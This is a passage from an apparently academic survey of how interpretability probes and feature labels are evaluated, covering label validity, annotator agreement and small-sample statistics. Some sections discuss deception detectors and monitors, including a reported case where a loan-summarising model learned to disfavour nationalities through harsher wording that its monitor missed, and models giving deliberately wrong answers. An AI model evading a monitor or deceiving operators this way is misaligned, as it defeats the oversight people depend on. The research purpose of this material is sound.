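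Baker and colleagues give a good argument for this indifference. Engineers who build brain-computer interfaces look for neural activity that predicts an intended movement. Activity that predicts the movement without driving any muscle could be ideal for controlling a robotic arm, and its lack of effect on the body would be an advantage. Engineers who adapt a trained network to a new task likewise need the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original network used it. If a text classifier does as well as a probe, builders of monitors can simply choose the one that costs less.

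They also consider a probe that scores well on a convenient test set a failure if it misses cases or raises too many false alarms on the inputs it receives in use, including inputs from people trying to evade it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to judging explanations by their usefulness but replies that a test of usefulness can also produce spurious findings, or "dead salmons", if it has no null model and no estimate of uncertainty. A more serious problem is that nobody has the deployment data when they build the probe. For some targets, such as a model that deceives its operators, they may not have a single natural example. They then have to argue that the probe will keep working, which usually depends on what they think it detects. For example, whether the sleeper-agent detector of MacDiarmid and colleagues would detect a model that had become deceptive without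 being trained to depends on why the detector worked. Even for brain-computer interfaces, Baker and colleagues cite research on macaques in which the usable patterns were largely ones the brain had already established. This suggests that whether a system itself uses a pattern has some bearing on how reliable the pattern is.

### One result, read four ways

Suppose a researcher wants to detect the tokens at which a model expresses doubt about an answer it has just given. A language model labels several thousand training tokens, and the researcher fits a logistic regression probe to their layer 20 activations. The researcher then hand-labels 50 tokens from other documents, 30 with doubt and 20 without. The probe classifies 48 correctly, or 96 percent, and both errors are doubtful tokens that it missed.

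On the decodability view, this is a success. If the tokens are independent, 48 out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 86 to 99 percent, far above the 60 percent that always answering "doubt" would achieve. The researcher can say that doubt, as labelled, is linearly decodable at layer 20, but not that layer 20 is better than layer 12, where the probe might have got 46.

Someone who holds the baseline view would not yet conclude anything about the model, because models often write "wait" or "hmm" when they express doubt. If a classifier that counts words gets 47 right, the probe has gained only one token by using the activations, which could easily be luck. If the classifier gets 33, the probe has found something that those words alone don't provide, and the next step is to give the text classifier more context and to try a network with random weights.

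On the use view, the probe's 96 percent accuracy shows only that the activations contain the information. To test whether the model uses it, the researcher would have to remove the direction and see whether the model stopped going back to check its answers. The probe's two errors might be the most interesting part of the result. If the model also failed to check its answer at those two tokens, it may have represented its own text incorrectly, and the probe may have tracked the model correctly while disagreeing with the hand labels.

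A builder of monitors would look first at the 20 tokens that don't express doubt. The probe raised no false alarms on them, but a probe with a false-positive rate of 14 percent would do the same about one time in twenty, and a monitor that flagged 14 percent of ordinary tokens would be useless. The builder would want to test the probe on thousands of tokens from real traffic before deciding anything, and would be happy to learn that the word counter scored 47, since it might use less compute.

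Five questions divide these readings:

- Do the labels measure the category they name? A monitor needs labels for the outcome it is meant to catch, while a claim of misrepresentation needs a true label that the model can get wrong.
- How much can a small hand-labelled set show? Fifty tokens are enough to beat 60 percent and far too few to establish a low false-positive rate.
- Does the score come from the model, the text or the probe? The baseline view stands or falls on this, and for a monitor it is mainly a matter of cost.
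- How far does the result generalise? Unseen documents of the same kind may be enough for a claim of decodability, but not for deployment.
- Does the model use the category? Only the use view makes this a condition of representation, though the answer may also affect how long a monitor keeps working.

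## Whether the labels measure the named category

A probe's high score supports a claim about a category, such as nouns, doubt or deception, only if the labels accurately mark that category. Some labels cover more than the named category. Others come from the same source as the classifier's output, which guarantees some agreement between them. For a category such as deception, the text may not contain enough information to determine the correct label.

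### Coarse labels

Suppose a classifier sorts 100 tokens into nouns, verbs, adjectives and function words (such as "the" and "of") and gets 62 right. Of the 38 errors, 28 confuse nouns, verbs and adjectives with one another. If the researcher then merges those three classes into one, "content word", and scores the same outputs again, the 28 errors count as correct. The score rises to 90, although neither the model nor the classifier has changed.

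If 80 of the 100 tokens are content words, a rule that always answers "content word" scores 80, so the gain over a constant answer is only 10 points. Kappa takes the class sizes into account. If the classifier also answers "content word" 80 times, then

$$p_e = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.69$$

which a widely used scale calls substantial agreement. But kappa does not correct for the merging. Say the tokens include 40 nouns, 25 verbs, 15 adjectives and 20 function words, and the classifier's totals match these. The kappa for the original four classes is then only 0.47. A probe could also reach 90 without knowing much grammar, because English has only a few hundred function words and a lookup list would find most of them.

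The figure of 90 is good evidence that activations separate content words from function words, but it is misleading when a paper reports it as evidence about parts of speech. A table of which classes the classifier confuses would show whether it distinguishes parts of speech or only these two groups, and is easy to include.

Coarse labels are harder to spot when they are descriptions in words. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) looks for interpretable directions with independent component analysis (ICA), a classical method that finds directions along which the activations are distributed very differently from a bell curve. An annotator labelled one component in GPT-2 Small "Scientific research, Citation". Its absolute score was 16.0 on a formal reference to a well-known machine learning paper, but only 0.1 on a sentence saying who led the team that published the same paper. A second expert suggested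 the label "scientific reference-title final period", since the component responds to the full stop after a title in a list of references. The original label would do well in a test that mixed references with random text, but it would lead a reader to expect high scores on a great deal of scientific prose to which the component barely responds.

### Circular labels

A label is circular if it comes from the same rule, output or examples that the classifier was built on. In the simplest case, the source is a surface rule. For example, a researcher who wants to detect doubt might label a token "doubt" whenever its sentence contains "wait" or "hmm". This is an easy way to get training data, but testing the probe on labels from the same rule measures only how well it has learned the rule. Texts written to show compliance with an instruction can have a similar problem, because their wording can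 reveal their labels.

A modest amount of independent labelling shows how much this matters. Suppose someone who knows neither the rule nor the probe's output labels a sample of tokens, and the rule matches this person's judgement on 70 percent of them. The probe matches the rule on 96 percent. On the remaining 4 percent the probe and the rule disagree, and with two classes exactly one of them is right each time. If the rule is right on all of these tokens, the probe's accuracy for doubt is 70 − 4 = 66 percent. If the probe is right on all of them, its accuracy is 74 percent. In general, for a rule with accuracy $r$ and a probe that agrees with the rule on a share $a$ of the same tokens,

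$$r - (1-a) \;\le\; \text{accuracy for the category} \;\le\; r + (1-a)$$

Testing the probe only against the rule would give an accuracy of 96 percent. More training would not help much, because a probe that matched the rule on 99 percent of tokens would still classify doubt correctly on only 69 to 71 percent.

People can introduce the same problem. An annotator who sees that the classifier has marked a token as doubt tends to ask whether doubt is a defensible reading, and it often is. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed something like this in *DECODE*, where three experts checked machine-written descriptions of SAE features. For each feature, the experts could read 20 passages that activate it and a summary of three language models' consensus on what it responds to. One expert read the summary first and later reversed three judgements in the machines' favour. Kim and colleagues call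 this anchoring and did not see it in the other two experts, who formed a hypothesis from the passages first.

Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, and at least one may have been a genuine correction. The expert at first found few matches for that feature's summary, "missing", but accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". Nobody can now tell whether the summary helped or misled the expert. An annotator's agreement with a suggestion is much less informative if they read the suggestion before forming their own judgment.

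A third kind of circularity can arise with clusters when researchers use the same examples to choose a name and to test it. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) groups words that one language model predicts better than another. The groups are based on a separate model's word embeddings and the two models' probabilities, so they aren't clusters of either model's activations, but they still need names. Claude 3.5 Sonnet names each group from at most 50 of its members, then sees the name again with examples and decides whether to keep it, replace it or reject the group. Tjuatja and Neubig rewrote inaccurate names themselves and discarded groups they could not repair. This is a sensible way to produce readable names, and they don't present it as a measure of accuracy. If they had reported how often Claude kept its own names, the figure would have been circular in two ways, because the model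 that chose the names would have judged them on the examples it used to choose them.

### Testing descriptions of features

Much of the evidence that SAE features have clear meanings comes from tests in which the same language model writes the descriptions and judges them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) used such a test. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared set of features, and the study trained its main crosscoders on a small model that writes children's stories. For each feature, GPT-4o received the 10 tokens with the highest activation and 15 tokens with none, each in a short context, and wrote a description of under 20 words. GPT-4o then marked which tokens fit the description in a new list of 10 top-activating tokens and 15 random ones.

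The study tested whether a new training penalty made crosscoder features harder to describe. For an ordinary crosscoder, GPT-4o recognised 90 percent of the top-activating tokens (the sensitivity) and correctly rejected 91 percent of the random ones (the specificity). For a crosscoder trained with the penalty, the figures were 88 and 92 percent. The test is reasonable for this purpose because it used the same judge and the same kind of examples for both crosscoders.

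The test is a much weaker measure of whether the descriptions are right. It leaves out all the tokens on which a feature is only mildly active, and a random token is unlikely to be a near miss, so a vague description can still pass. Several descriptions in this study include the condition that a word occurs "in narrative contexts", which rules out almost nothing in a corpus of stories.

The proportions of active and inactive examples are also far from those in ordinary text. The crosscoder has 1,536 features and keeps about 20 active per token, so an average feature is active on about 1.3 percent of tokens. If someone used the descriptions to predict activity on 10,000 tokens, with a sensitivity of 88 percent and a specificity of 92 percent, they would correctly flag about 114 of the 130 active tokens and wrongly flag about 790 others. Only about one flag in eight would be right. Even this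 figure assumes that GPT-4o recognises weak activations as easily as the strongest ones.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, had already shown why a contrast between top and random examples is easy. Imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the description "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description predicts is false. A test with five top-activating examples and five random ones will detect this only if one of the random examples happens to contain "2001". If a share $n$ of the examples in the corpus contain it, the probability is

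$$1 - (1-n)^5 \approx 5n$$

or about one in 200 if one example in a thousand contains "2001". The other 199 tests would give the false description a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues then ran a harder test on the best-known set of automatic descriptions, which Bills and colleagues had produced with GPT-4 for about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 had also scored each description by using it to predict the neuron's activity. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 descriptions from the top 0.6 percent by score. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit the description and checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the description. Neurons were active on 64 percent of the text that fit their descriptions, and only half of the text that activated them fit. The mean F1 was 0.56.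 One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence, missed "Thursday" in another and was active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

GPT-4's own score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. This is probably partly because all 300 descriptions scored at least 0.8, and such a narrow range leaves little room for a correlation. Even so, users could not rely on the score to decide which of the top descriptions to trust. The descriptions were still better than randomly chosen ones, which gave an F1 of zero.

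Combining neurons made their descriptions look better, but most of the performance came from the probe. A linear probe on the 16 neurons whose descriptions best matched a concept reached an F1 of 0.73, while a probe on 16 random neurons from one layer reached 0.69, so choosing neurons by their descriptions added little.

Human readers are also prone to this problem. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron and looked for a shared pattern. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a Quora dataset were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were about dated historical events, and those from novels were about people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. The neurons they measured had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

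Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested whether people would find patterns in random directions. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent of the sets for random directions and 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. The patterns in the top-activating sentences were real, but they appeared about as often for random directions as for neurons, so finding one is no reason to think that a neuron represents a concept. The paper attributes this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction will therefore include a cluster of similar ones, and which cluster depends on the dataset.

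### What agreement between annotators shows

The two annotators in the BERT experiment mostly agreed on whether the sentences they saw shared a pattern. One found a pattern and the other did not in only 8 percent of the sets for neurons and 18 percent of the sets for random directions, compared with 38 percent for random sentences. This agreement did not protect against wrongly concluding that neuron 221 detects questions about songs. Agreement shows that people can apply a label consistently to the examples they saw, but not that the label holds for other examples.

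How researchers choose those examples affects the figure too. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, studied which kinds of language model features predict human brain activity. GPT-4 sorted SAE features into five types: semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction and other. Two graduate students in computational linguistics checked 500 features per layer, 100 of each type. The overall kappa was 0.81, but it was only 0.58 for "other", the type for features that fit nowhere else or are hard to interpret. Overall disagreement was 14 percent, and the annotators moved 11 percent of the features that GPT-4 had called semantic to another type.

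These are good figures for the four named types. The overall value, though, depends on taking 100 features of each type, which gives "other" a weight of one fifth however common such features are. They may be very common. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the three experts placed between 43 and 46 percent of an SAE's features in a class for noise with no coherent pattern, though they studied a different model and most of their labels were extended automatically from a few made by hand. If hard cases make up nearly half of the features in use, a sample in which they make up a fifth will overstate how well people agree. It also matters whether annotators label the features from scratch or review GPT-4's answers, because a reviewer needs a reason to object to an existing answer.

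Kim and colleagues report lower agreement on a harder task. Their experts sorted the 16,384 features of an SAE trained on Gemma-2-9b into five diagnostic classes:

- well explained
- a concept split arbitrarily between two features
- noise
- a description that misses a pattern in spelling or form
- a description that misses the context

Cohen's kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.481 to 0.663. The experts disagreed mainly about how strict to be, with one calling a feature well explained and another calling it noise. An automatic baseline that relied on the usual description scores recognised only 10 percent of the noisy features and called 58 percent of them well explained. The experts' sessions recognised 67 to 87 percent of the noisy features. But the baseline recognised 84 percent of the well-explained features, against 55 to 75 percent for the experts, so part of the difference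 is that the experts were stricter.

Both comparisons need a set of correct answers, but none exists. One of the paper's authors supplied the reference labels for 233 features after consulting the reasons that the language model Claude Opus 4.8 gave for its own choices. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these labels reflect one person's reading of the classes. They also advise looking at the evidence before the machine's suggestion, and that advice would apply to the author who supplied the labels.

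Agreement between annotators is most useful for checking probe scores that look too high. If a second competent annotator matches the first on 86 percent of tokens and a probe matches the first on 95 percent, the probe has probably learned some of the first annotator's habits along with the category. Researchers can't detect this with only one annotator, human or machine. Jeong and colleagues used GPT-5 to label reasoning steps, but they did at least include a human check of the labels.

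### When the text does not settle the label

A careful reader can usually tell whether "walk" is a verb in a given sentence, but whether a false statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They think finding such examples is the main bottleneck for research on detectors. They worry most about strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something.

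One difficulty is telling strategy from reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without considering what they believe, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will infer. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the opossum. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the loan decisions. Training rewarded the summarising model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, and the monitor did not detect this. The summaries would read the same whether the model was planning to hide information or had just learned a habit of harsher wording.

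Role-play is another reason to doubt that labels measure lying, because researchers often get models to lie by putting them in a story. In one item from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent who guards classified documents and knows about a security incident. When the President asks whether there has been a breach, Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure and described its own rigid posture and steady voice. The benchmark's procedure counts this reply as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. But the model may be writing fiction, as a novelist does, without trying to deceive anyone.

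Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use. Three of them rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the MASK prompts, its answer was often an AI safety researcher. They concede that asking the question may itself lead a model to treat the scene as fiction when it otherwise might not.

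A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it gave its name as Qwen and was hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. If a researcher labels "I am Qwen" a lie because Gemini gives its real name elsewhere, they are assuming that its belief was the same under both prompts. Smith and colleagues think the belief probably changed. They can only infer this from behaviour, as with any claim about a model's beliefs, but obedience alone does not easily explain why the "pretend" instruction had a different effect.

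These doubts apply to the labels used to train probes. One dataset asks a question about dangerous biology and adds that a correct answer will help the user build a weapon. If the model gets a question wrong that it can normally answer, the dataset labels the answer deceptive. In an early version of the dataset, Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted to mislead the user would be unlikely to say so, which suggests that Gemma was trying to refuse while still following the instruction to reply with a single letter. The labelling rule is a surface rule in the sense described above, and a probe could match it almost perfectly without detecting any intention to deceive. A similar objection applies to emotion labels taken from the instructions for a story.

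Two workarounds help a little. Researchers can target known falsehoods, which are statements that contradict what the model believes. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts. Alternatively, they can take labels from the model's written reasoning, where a stated plan to deceive is usually unambiguous. This method labels deception as honest if the model doesn't write it down, so a detector that only reacts to words about deceiving would get a perfect score. That detector would miss deception that the written reasoning doesn't reveal, and catching such deception is the best reason to use a probe.

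Labelling a pattern of behaviour is more promising than labelling a single transcript. Researchers can vary what the prompt implies about the audience's knowledge and check whether the model's false statements change accordingly. This takes many runs per label, and a model that recognises the test could still mislead the researchers.

### Repairing labels and using imperfect ones

Most of these problems have known remedies when the text is enough to determine the category. The basic remedy is blind double annotation, in which two people label the same examples without seeing each other's labels, the classifier's output or any suggested name, and the researchers calculate agreement before anyone discusses the differences. Researchers can also include examples from random directions, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, to measure how often people find a pattern in them anyway.

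Matched counterexamples test whether a label is too broad. After reading the strongest examples for a component, the annotators in Liu and Han's study wrote a working label and then composed pairs of prompts, each with one prompt that should activate the component and a similar one that should not. For a component labelled "After", the sentence "The puppy ran after the ball" scored 22.7 in absolute value, and replacing "after" with "through" reduced this to 1.5. For "Gaming language", they rewrote a sentence about a tank and healers to be about a manager and a team, keeping its structure, and the score fell from 16.4 to 0.3. Random text would almost never contain such closely matched pairs.

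When a pattern was ambiguous, they also looked at examples with middling scores, scores near zero and scores of the opposite sign. It would be better to do this every time, because a label can seem unambiguous when the annotator has seen only the extremes. Kim and colleagues routinely took five examples from each quarter of a feature's activation range. They also had experts compare similar features side by side. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Someone who read only the first feature's examples would have had no reason to suspect this exception.

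Annotators were highly confident in their labels for 127 of 150 randomly chosen ICA components from three models. A second expert then wrote new test prompts for each of the 127, ran them through the model and judged that the results fully supported 121 labels and partially supported the other 6. The model's scores on the new prompts are evidence for the labels, because they could have contradicted a wrong label. But the second expert knew each original label, chose prompts to suit it and decided what counted as support, so the lack of rejections is weaker evidence than it would have been in a blind test.

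Imperfect labels can still support claims about totals. If errors are random and equally likely in both directions, they shrink a difference between groups without reversing it. For an error rate $e$ below one half,

$$\text{observed difference} = (1 - 2e) \times \text{true difference}$$

Suppose 60 percent of the features in one layer and 40 percent in another are semantic. If 14 percent of labels were wrong at random, a researcher would count about 57 and 43 percent, and would still be right that the first layer has more. Biased errors are more dangerous because they can make equal layers look different. If half the features in each layer were semantic, but the labeller called 14 percent of the non-semantic features semantic in the first layer only, the researcher would count 57 percent in the first layer and 50 percent in the second.

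Guo and colleagues rely on this kind of argument. Their main result is that semantic features alone reach 94 percent of the best performance in predicting brain activity. The overall pattern held when they relabelled features with another language model, randomly altered some labels and kept only the confident ones. Random alterations test only for random errors. Relabelling with a different model is more informative, but it would miss a bias that both models share. The paper raises this possibility when discussing the use of one language model to categorise another.

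The experts in the study by Kim and colleagues also disagreed about individual features but agreed on the overall pattern. All three found noise to be far more common than descriptions that missed a pattern. Most of their totals came from a classifier that extended their labels to the rest of the SAE, and it performed poorly, with a macro F1 of 0.23 to 0.29 against the reference labels. But noise was also more common among the labels they assigned by hand, where it accounted for 16 of 21, 20 of 29 and 25 of 31 failures of these two kinds. This suggests that retraining the SAE would help more than rewriting the descriptions. It doesn't show whether the description of a particular feature is correct, which matters for a safety monitor built on a single feature.

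## What a small hand-labelled set can show

Careful labelling is slow, so a researcher may have only a few dozen hand-labelled tokens, each with an activation of several thousand numbers. The researcher can use these tokens to train a probe or to test one. A probe trained on very few examples may be poor, but a large test set will show how poor it is. If the test set is small, a good probe and a mediocre one can get the same score, and the researcher can't tell from the rest of the study which one they have.

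### Sampling error

In the earlier example of a probe for doubt, 50 hand-labelled tokens formed the test set and the probe classified 48 of them correctly. If the tokens are independent, the number of correct answers behaves like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin:

$$P(X = k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy the probe would have on an unlimited supply of such tokens. An exact 95 percent confidence interval collects the values of $p$ that are compatible with the result. Its lower end is the accuracy at which 48 or more correct answers would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and its upper end is the accuracy at which 48 or fewer would be that rare. For 48 out of 50, the interval runs from 86.3 to 99.5 percent. The shortcut in most textbooks, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, works badly here and puts the upper end above 100 percent.

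A perfect score also leaves uncertainty. The probe was right on all 20 tokens that expressed no doubt, and the lower end of the 95 percent interval solves $p^{20} = 0.025$, which gives 83 percent. The probe might therefore wrongly flag as many as 17 percent of such tokens. Checks on labels have similar uncertainty. People checked GPT-5's reasoning labels on 84 spans, and the interval for its agreement with the human majority runs from about 66 to 85 percent.

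With a small sample, a classifier can also score well even when the classes don't differ. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, generated random numbers, divided them arbitrarily into two classes and ran standard classifiers on them with cross-validation. With few examples, accuracy sometimes reached 70 percent or more. They also calculated that, to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, a two-class accuracy has to exceed 70 percent with 20 examples, 58 percent with 100 and 53.6 percent with 500.

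These thresholds assume that every example is an independent coin toss. A permutation test makes fewer assumptions. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels, reruns the analysis, and records the accuracy. If the labels had no relationship to the activations, the real accuracy would beat all of 99 shuffled runs only 1 percent of the time. Each shuffled run has to repeat every step that used the labels, including any choice of layer, or the real accuracy will beat the shuffled runs too easily.

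AUROC has a similar margin of error. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, use its known variance for a probe whose scores have no relation to the labels:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{AUROC}) = \frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}$$

With 30 positive and 20 negative tokens, a useless probe's score has a standard deviation of 0.084, so it would exceed 0.64 about one time in twenty. Hai and Li are mainly concerned with tests that miss a real effect. They imagine an auditor whose probe for gender information scores 0.55 on a hundred sentences, few of which mention gender. The auditor might conclude that the model is unbiased, but Hai and Li recommend calling the result "underpowered", because so small a test could easily miss a real effect. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many examples.

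In practice the errors tend to be larger than the coin-toss formula implies, at least when the same small dataset is used to both train and test the classifier. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, simulated a classifier with a true accuracy of 75 percent and compared its cross-validated score with its accuracy on 10,000 new examples. With 100 examples, the central 90 percent of differences between the two extended about 10 points either way, while the formula gives 7. The paper's rough guide is 15 points either way for 30 examples, 10 for 100, 6 for 300 and 3 for 1,000. The formula leaves out the variation that comes from training a different classifier in each round of cross-validation, and it assumes that examples are independent, which they rarely are in real data.

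Many papers report the spread of scores across cross-validation folds as an error bar. This bar is too short because the training sets for different folds share most of their data. In Varoquaux's simulations, it was at best about 0.7 times the correct length.

### Fifty points in 4,096 dimensions

Accuracy on the training examples is worth even less than a score on a small test set. Put the 50 activations in the rows of a matrix $H$ with 4,096 columns, and write the labels as a vector $y$ of plus and minus ones. If no row is a weighted sum of the others, the equation

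$$H w = y$$

has a solution for every possible $y$. One solution is $w = H^\top (H H^\top)^{-1} y$. The weights $w$ then give each token exactly its recorded label, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Fifty real activations will almost always meet the condition, unless some are copies of each other.

Thomas Cover worked out the general rule in 1965. A linear classifier with an offset can produce every labelling of up to $d+1$ points in $d$ dimensions, provided the points are in general position (they have no special alignment). With $2(d+1)$ points, it can still produce half of all labellings. In 4,096 dimensions, it can therefore produce every labelling of 4,097 points and half of all labellings of 8,194 points. Most hand-labelled sets have far fewer than 4,097 examples.

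Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, explain why it is easy to overlook how little a clean separation can show when there are as many dimensions as points. People picture a line between two clouds of points on a page, where a clean separation would be impressive. Separating 100 points in 100 dimensions is more like drawing a line between just two points, which is always possible.

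A penalty on large weights may stop the probe from fitting every training label, but the training accuracy will still be far too high. The probe may still be good, because infinitely many directions separate the 50 training tokens and some of them may separate new tokens very well. The only way to tell whether training found one of those directions is to test the probe on tokens that were not used to fit it.

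### Choosing the best layer

Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of 32 layers on other data, scores all 32 on the same 50 hand-labelled tokens and reports the best. Suppose also that every probe has a true accuracy of exactly 80 percent, so there is nothing to choose between them. A single score has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 5.7 \text{ points}$$

If the layers' errors are independent, the best of the 32 scores will average about 91 percent. The 11 extra points are luck, and the confidence interval for a single probe does not account for them. With 5,000 test tokens, picking the best score would add only about 1 point.

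Each layer adds to the vector from the layer before, so probes at neighbouring layers tend to fail on the same tokens. If a batch of test tokens happens to be easy, all the scores rise together, and picking the highest adds bias only through the differences between layers. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors at any two layers, the expected best score is about 85 percent, compared with 91 percent if the layers were independent. The remaining bias is still as large as many of the improvements that papers report.

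Choosing features can inflate accuracy more than choosing layers because there are many more features to choose from. Among 4,096 columns of pure noise, the best will have a correlation of about 0.5 with the labels of 50 tokens. If a researcher picks the best few dozen columns using all 50 tokens and only then cross-validates, the classifier will be right almost every time. The researcher has already used the test tokens to pick the columns, so they are not truly held out.

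Neuroscientists found this error in their own field years before probes of language models became common. In 2009, Kriegeskorte and colleagues reanalysed brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and made one of two judgements about them. The researchers used all the data to select voxels (the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures) that responded differently across conditions. They then split the data properly, training a classifier on odd-numbered runs and testing it on even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the kind of object and which judgement the person was making with more than 90 percent accuracy.

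Kriegeskorte and colleagues got equivalent results when they put random numbers through the same analysis. After they stopped using the test runs to select voxels, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the judgement, which had looked like a solid finding. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75 percent but remained significant. A biased analysis can therefore exaggerate a real effect or invent one, and the inflated score alone does not show which has happened.

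They also read all 134 brain-imaging studies that five leading journals published in 2008. In 57 of them (42 percent), at least one analysis used the same data for selection and testing. They did not think all 57 papers reached wrong conclusions, since the distortion might be small or the affected analysis unimportant to the main claim.

Choosing the analysis settings that score best on a small dataset can also produce a false result. Varoquaux took scans of a person viewing faces and places and swapped the labels in every second session, so that no classifier should do better than 50 percent. Nearly 50 ordinary combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing scored between 44 and 52 percent on all 12 sessions. On subsets of four sessions, the highest score was 71 percent. A researcher who tried every combination and reported only the best one would have had a publishable result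 even though there was no effect to find.

Nested cross-validation removes the selection bias. In the example with 32 layers, the researcher would set aside 10 of the 50 tokens, find the best layer on the other 40 and score that layer on the 10. The researcher would do this five times, setting aside a different 10 each time, so that every token is used for scoring once. If the hand-labelled tokens also have to train the probes, the researcher needs to choose the layer by a second cross-validation within each group of 40, which is why the method is called "nested".

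The averaged score in the example would be 80 percent, apart from sampling error. It estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer, which may differ between rounds. Nesting doesn't reduce sampling error, because the test still consists of 50 tokens.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a model that decides whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. They tested whether its activations already contain the decision before it writes any reasoning. With nested layer selection, the probe's AUROC was 0.664 (reported spread 0.034), against 0.631 (0.053) for a classifier that had only the text, and they concluded there was little evidence of an early decision. Picking the best layer on the test data could easily have widened that gap enough to look like a discovery. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976, which is too high for layer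 selection to plausibly explain.

### How a split can push accuracy below chance

Small datasets can also bias a score downwards. Suppose a dataset has 25 tokens labelled "doubt" and 25 labelled "no doubt", and a classifier ignores the activations and always predicts the most common training label. Its true accuracy on balanced data is 50 percent, but it scores 0 percent under leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests each token in turn after training on the other 49. When the test token is labelled "doubt", the training set has 24 "doubt" tokens and 25 "no doubt" tokens, so the classifier wrongly predicts "no doubt". The reverse happens when the test token is labelled "no doubt".

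A less extreme case came up in a forum discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024). Marks trained linear probes on Llama-2-13B using 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and 1,500 negated versions, training on a random 80 percent and testing on the rest. As a control, Marks shuffled the model's weights. A probe for whether a statement was true should then have scored about 50 percent, but some accuracies were lower. A reader asked how a sensible probe could do worse than guessing.

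The participants settled on an explanation based on the balance of the data. Suppose ten statements mention India, five of them true and five false. If the random split puts five true statements and three false ones in the training set, a probe may learn to associate India with truth if it finds no better signal. It then gets both of the remaining statements wrong, because both are false. Because the full collection is fixed and balanced, any surplus of one label in the training set leaves a shortage of that label in the test set. With 2,400 training examples in 5,120 dimensions, the probe could easily fit these chance imbalances.

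Marks accepted this explanation and reran the experiment on 10,000 generated inputs as a sanity check. The very low scores did not recur. This supports the explanation, but the new inputs were also of a different kind from the city statements, which could also explain the change. One participant suggested sampling the training and test sets with replacement, which removes the link between them but lets some examples appear in both.

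An accuracy clearly below 50 percent on balanced data is a reason to inspect the split before looking for meaning in the activations. It is also a reason to avoid leave-one-out cross-validation, which is tempting when labels are scarce. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (2017), a review of cross-validation in neuroimaging, found that leave-one-out gives unstable and biased estimates. Varoquaux recommends repeatedly holding out a random 20 percent of the data, although this does not eliminate large error bars.

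### Tokens from the same document

Every interval so far has assumed independent tokens. Researchers usually label several tokens from each document, and a probe that misreads one writer's way of expressing doubt will probably misread it again a few lines later. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures this resemblance. Here it is the correlation between the results, right or wrong, for two tokens from the same document. With $n$ tokens in total and $m$ from each document, the effective sample size is

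$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For 50 tokens from five documents and $\rho = 0.3$, the denominator is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$, so the tokens carry as much information as about 14 independent ones. The lower end of the interval for an accuracy of 96 percent then drops from 86 percent to roughly 70 percent.

More labels from the same five documents would hardly help. With 100 tokens from each, the researcher would have 500 labels but an effective sample size of 16. However many tokens the researcher labels, the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of documents divided by $\rho$, which is about 17 here. Labelling two tokens from each of 25 documents gives an effective sample size of about 38 with only 50 labels, so spreading the labels across more documents is much better.

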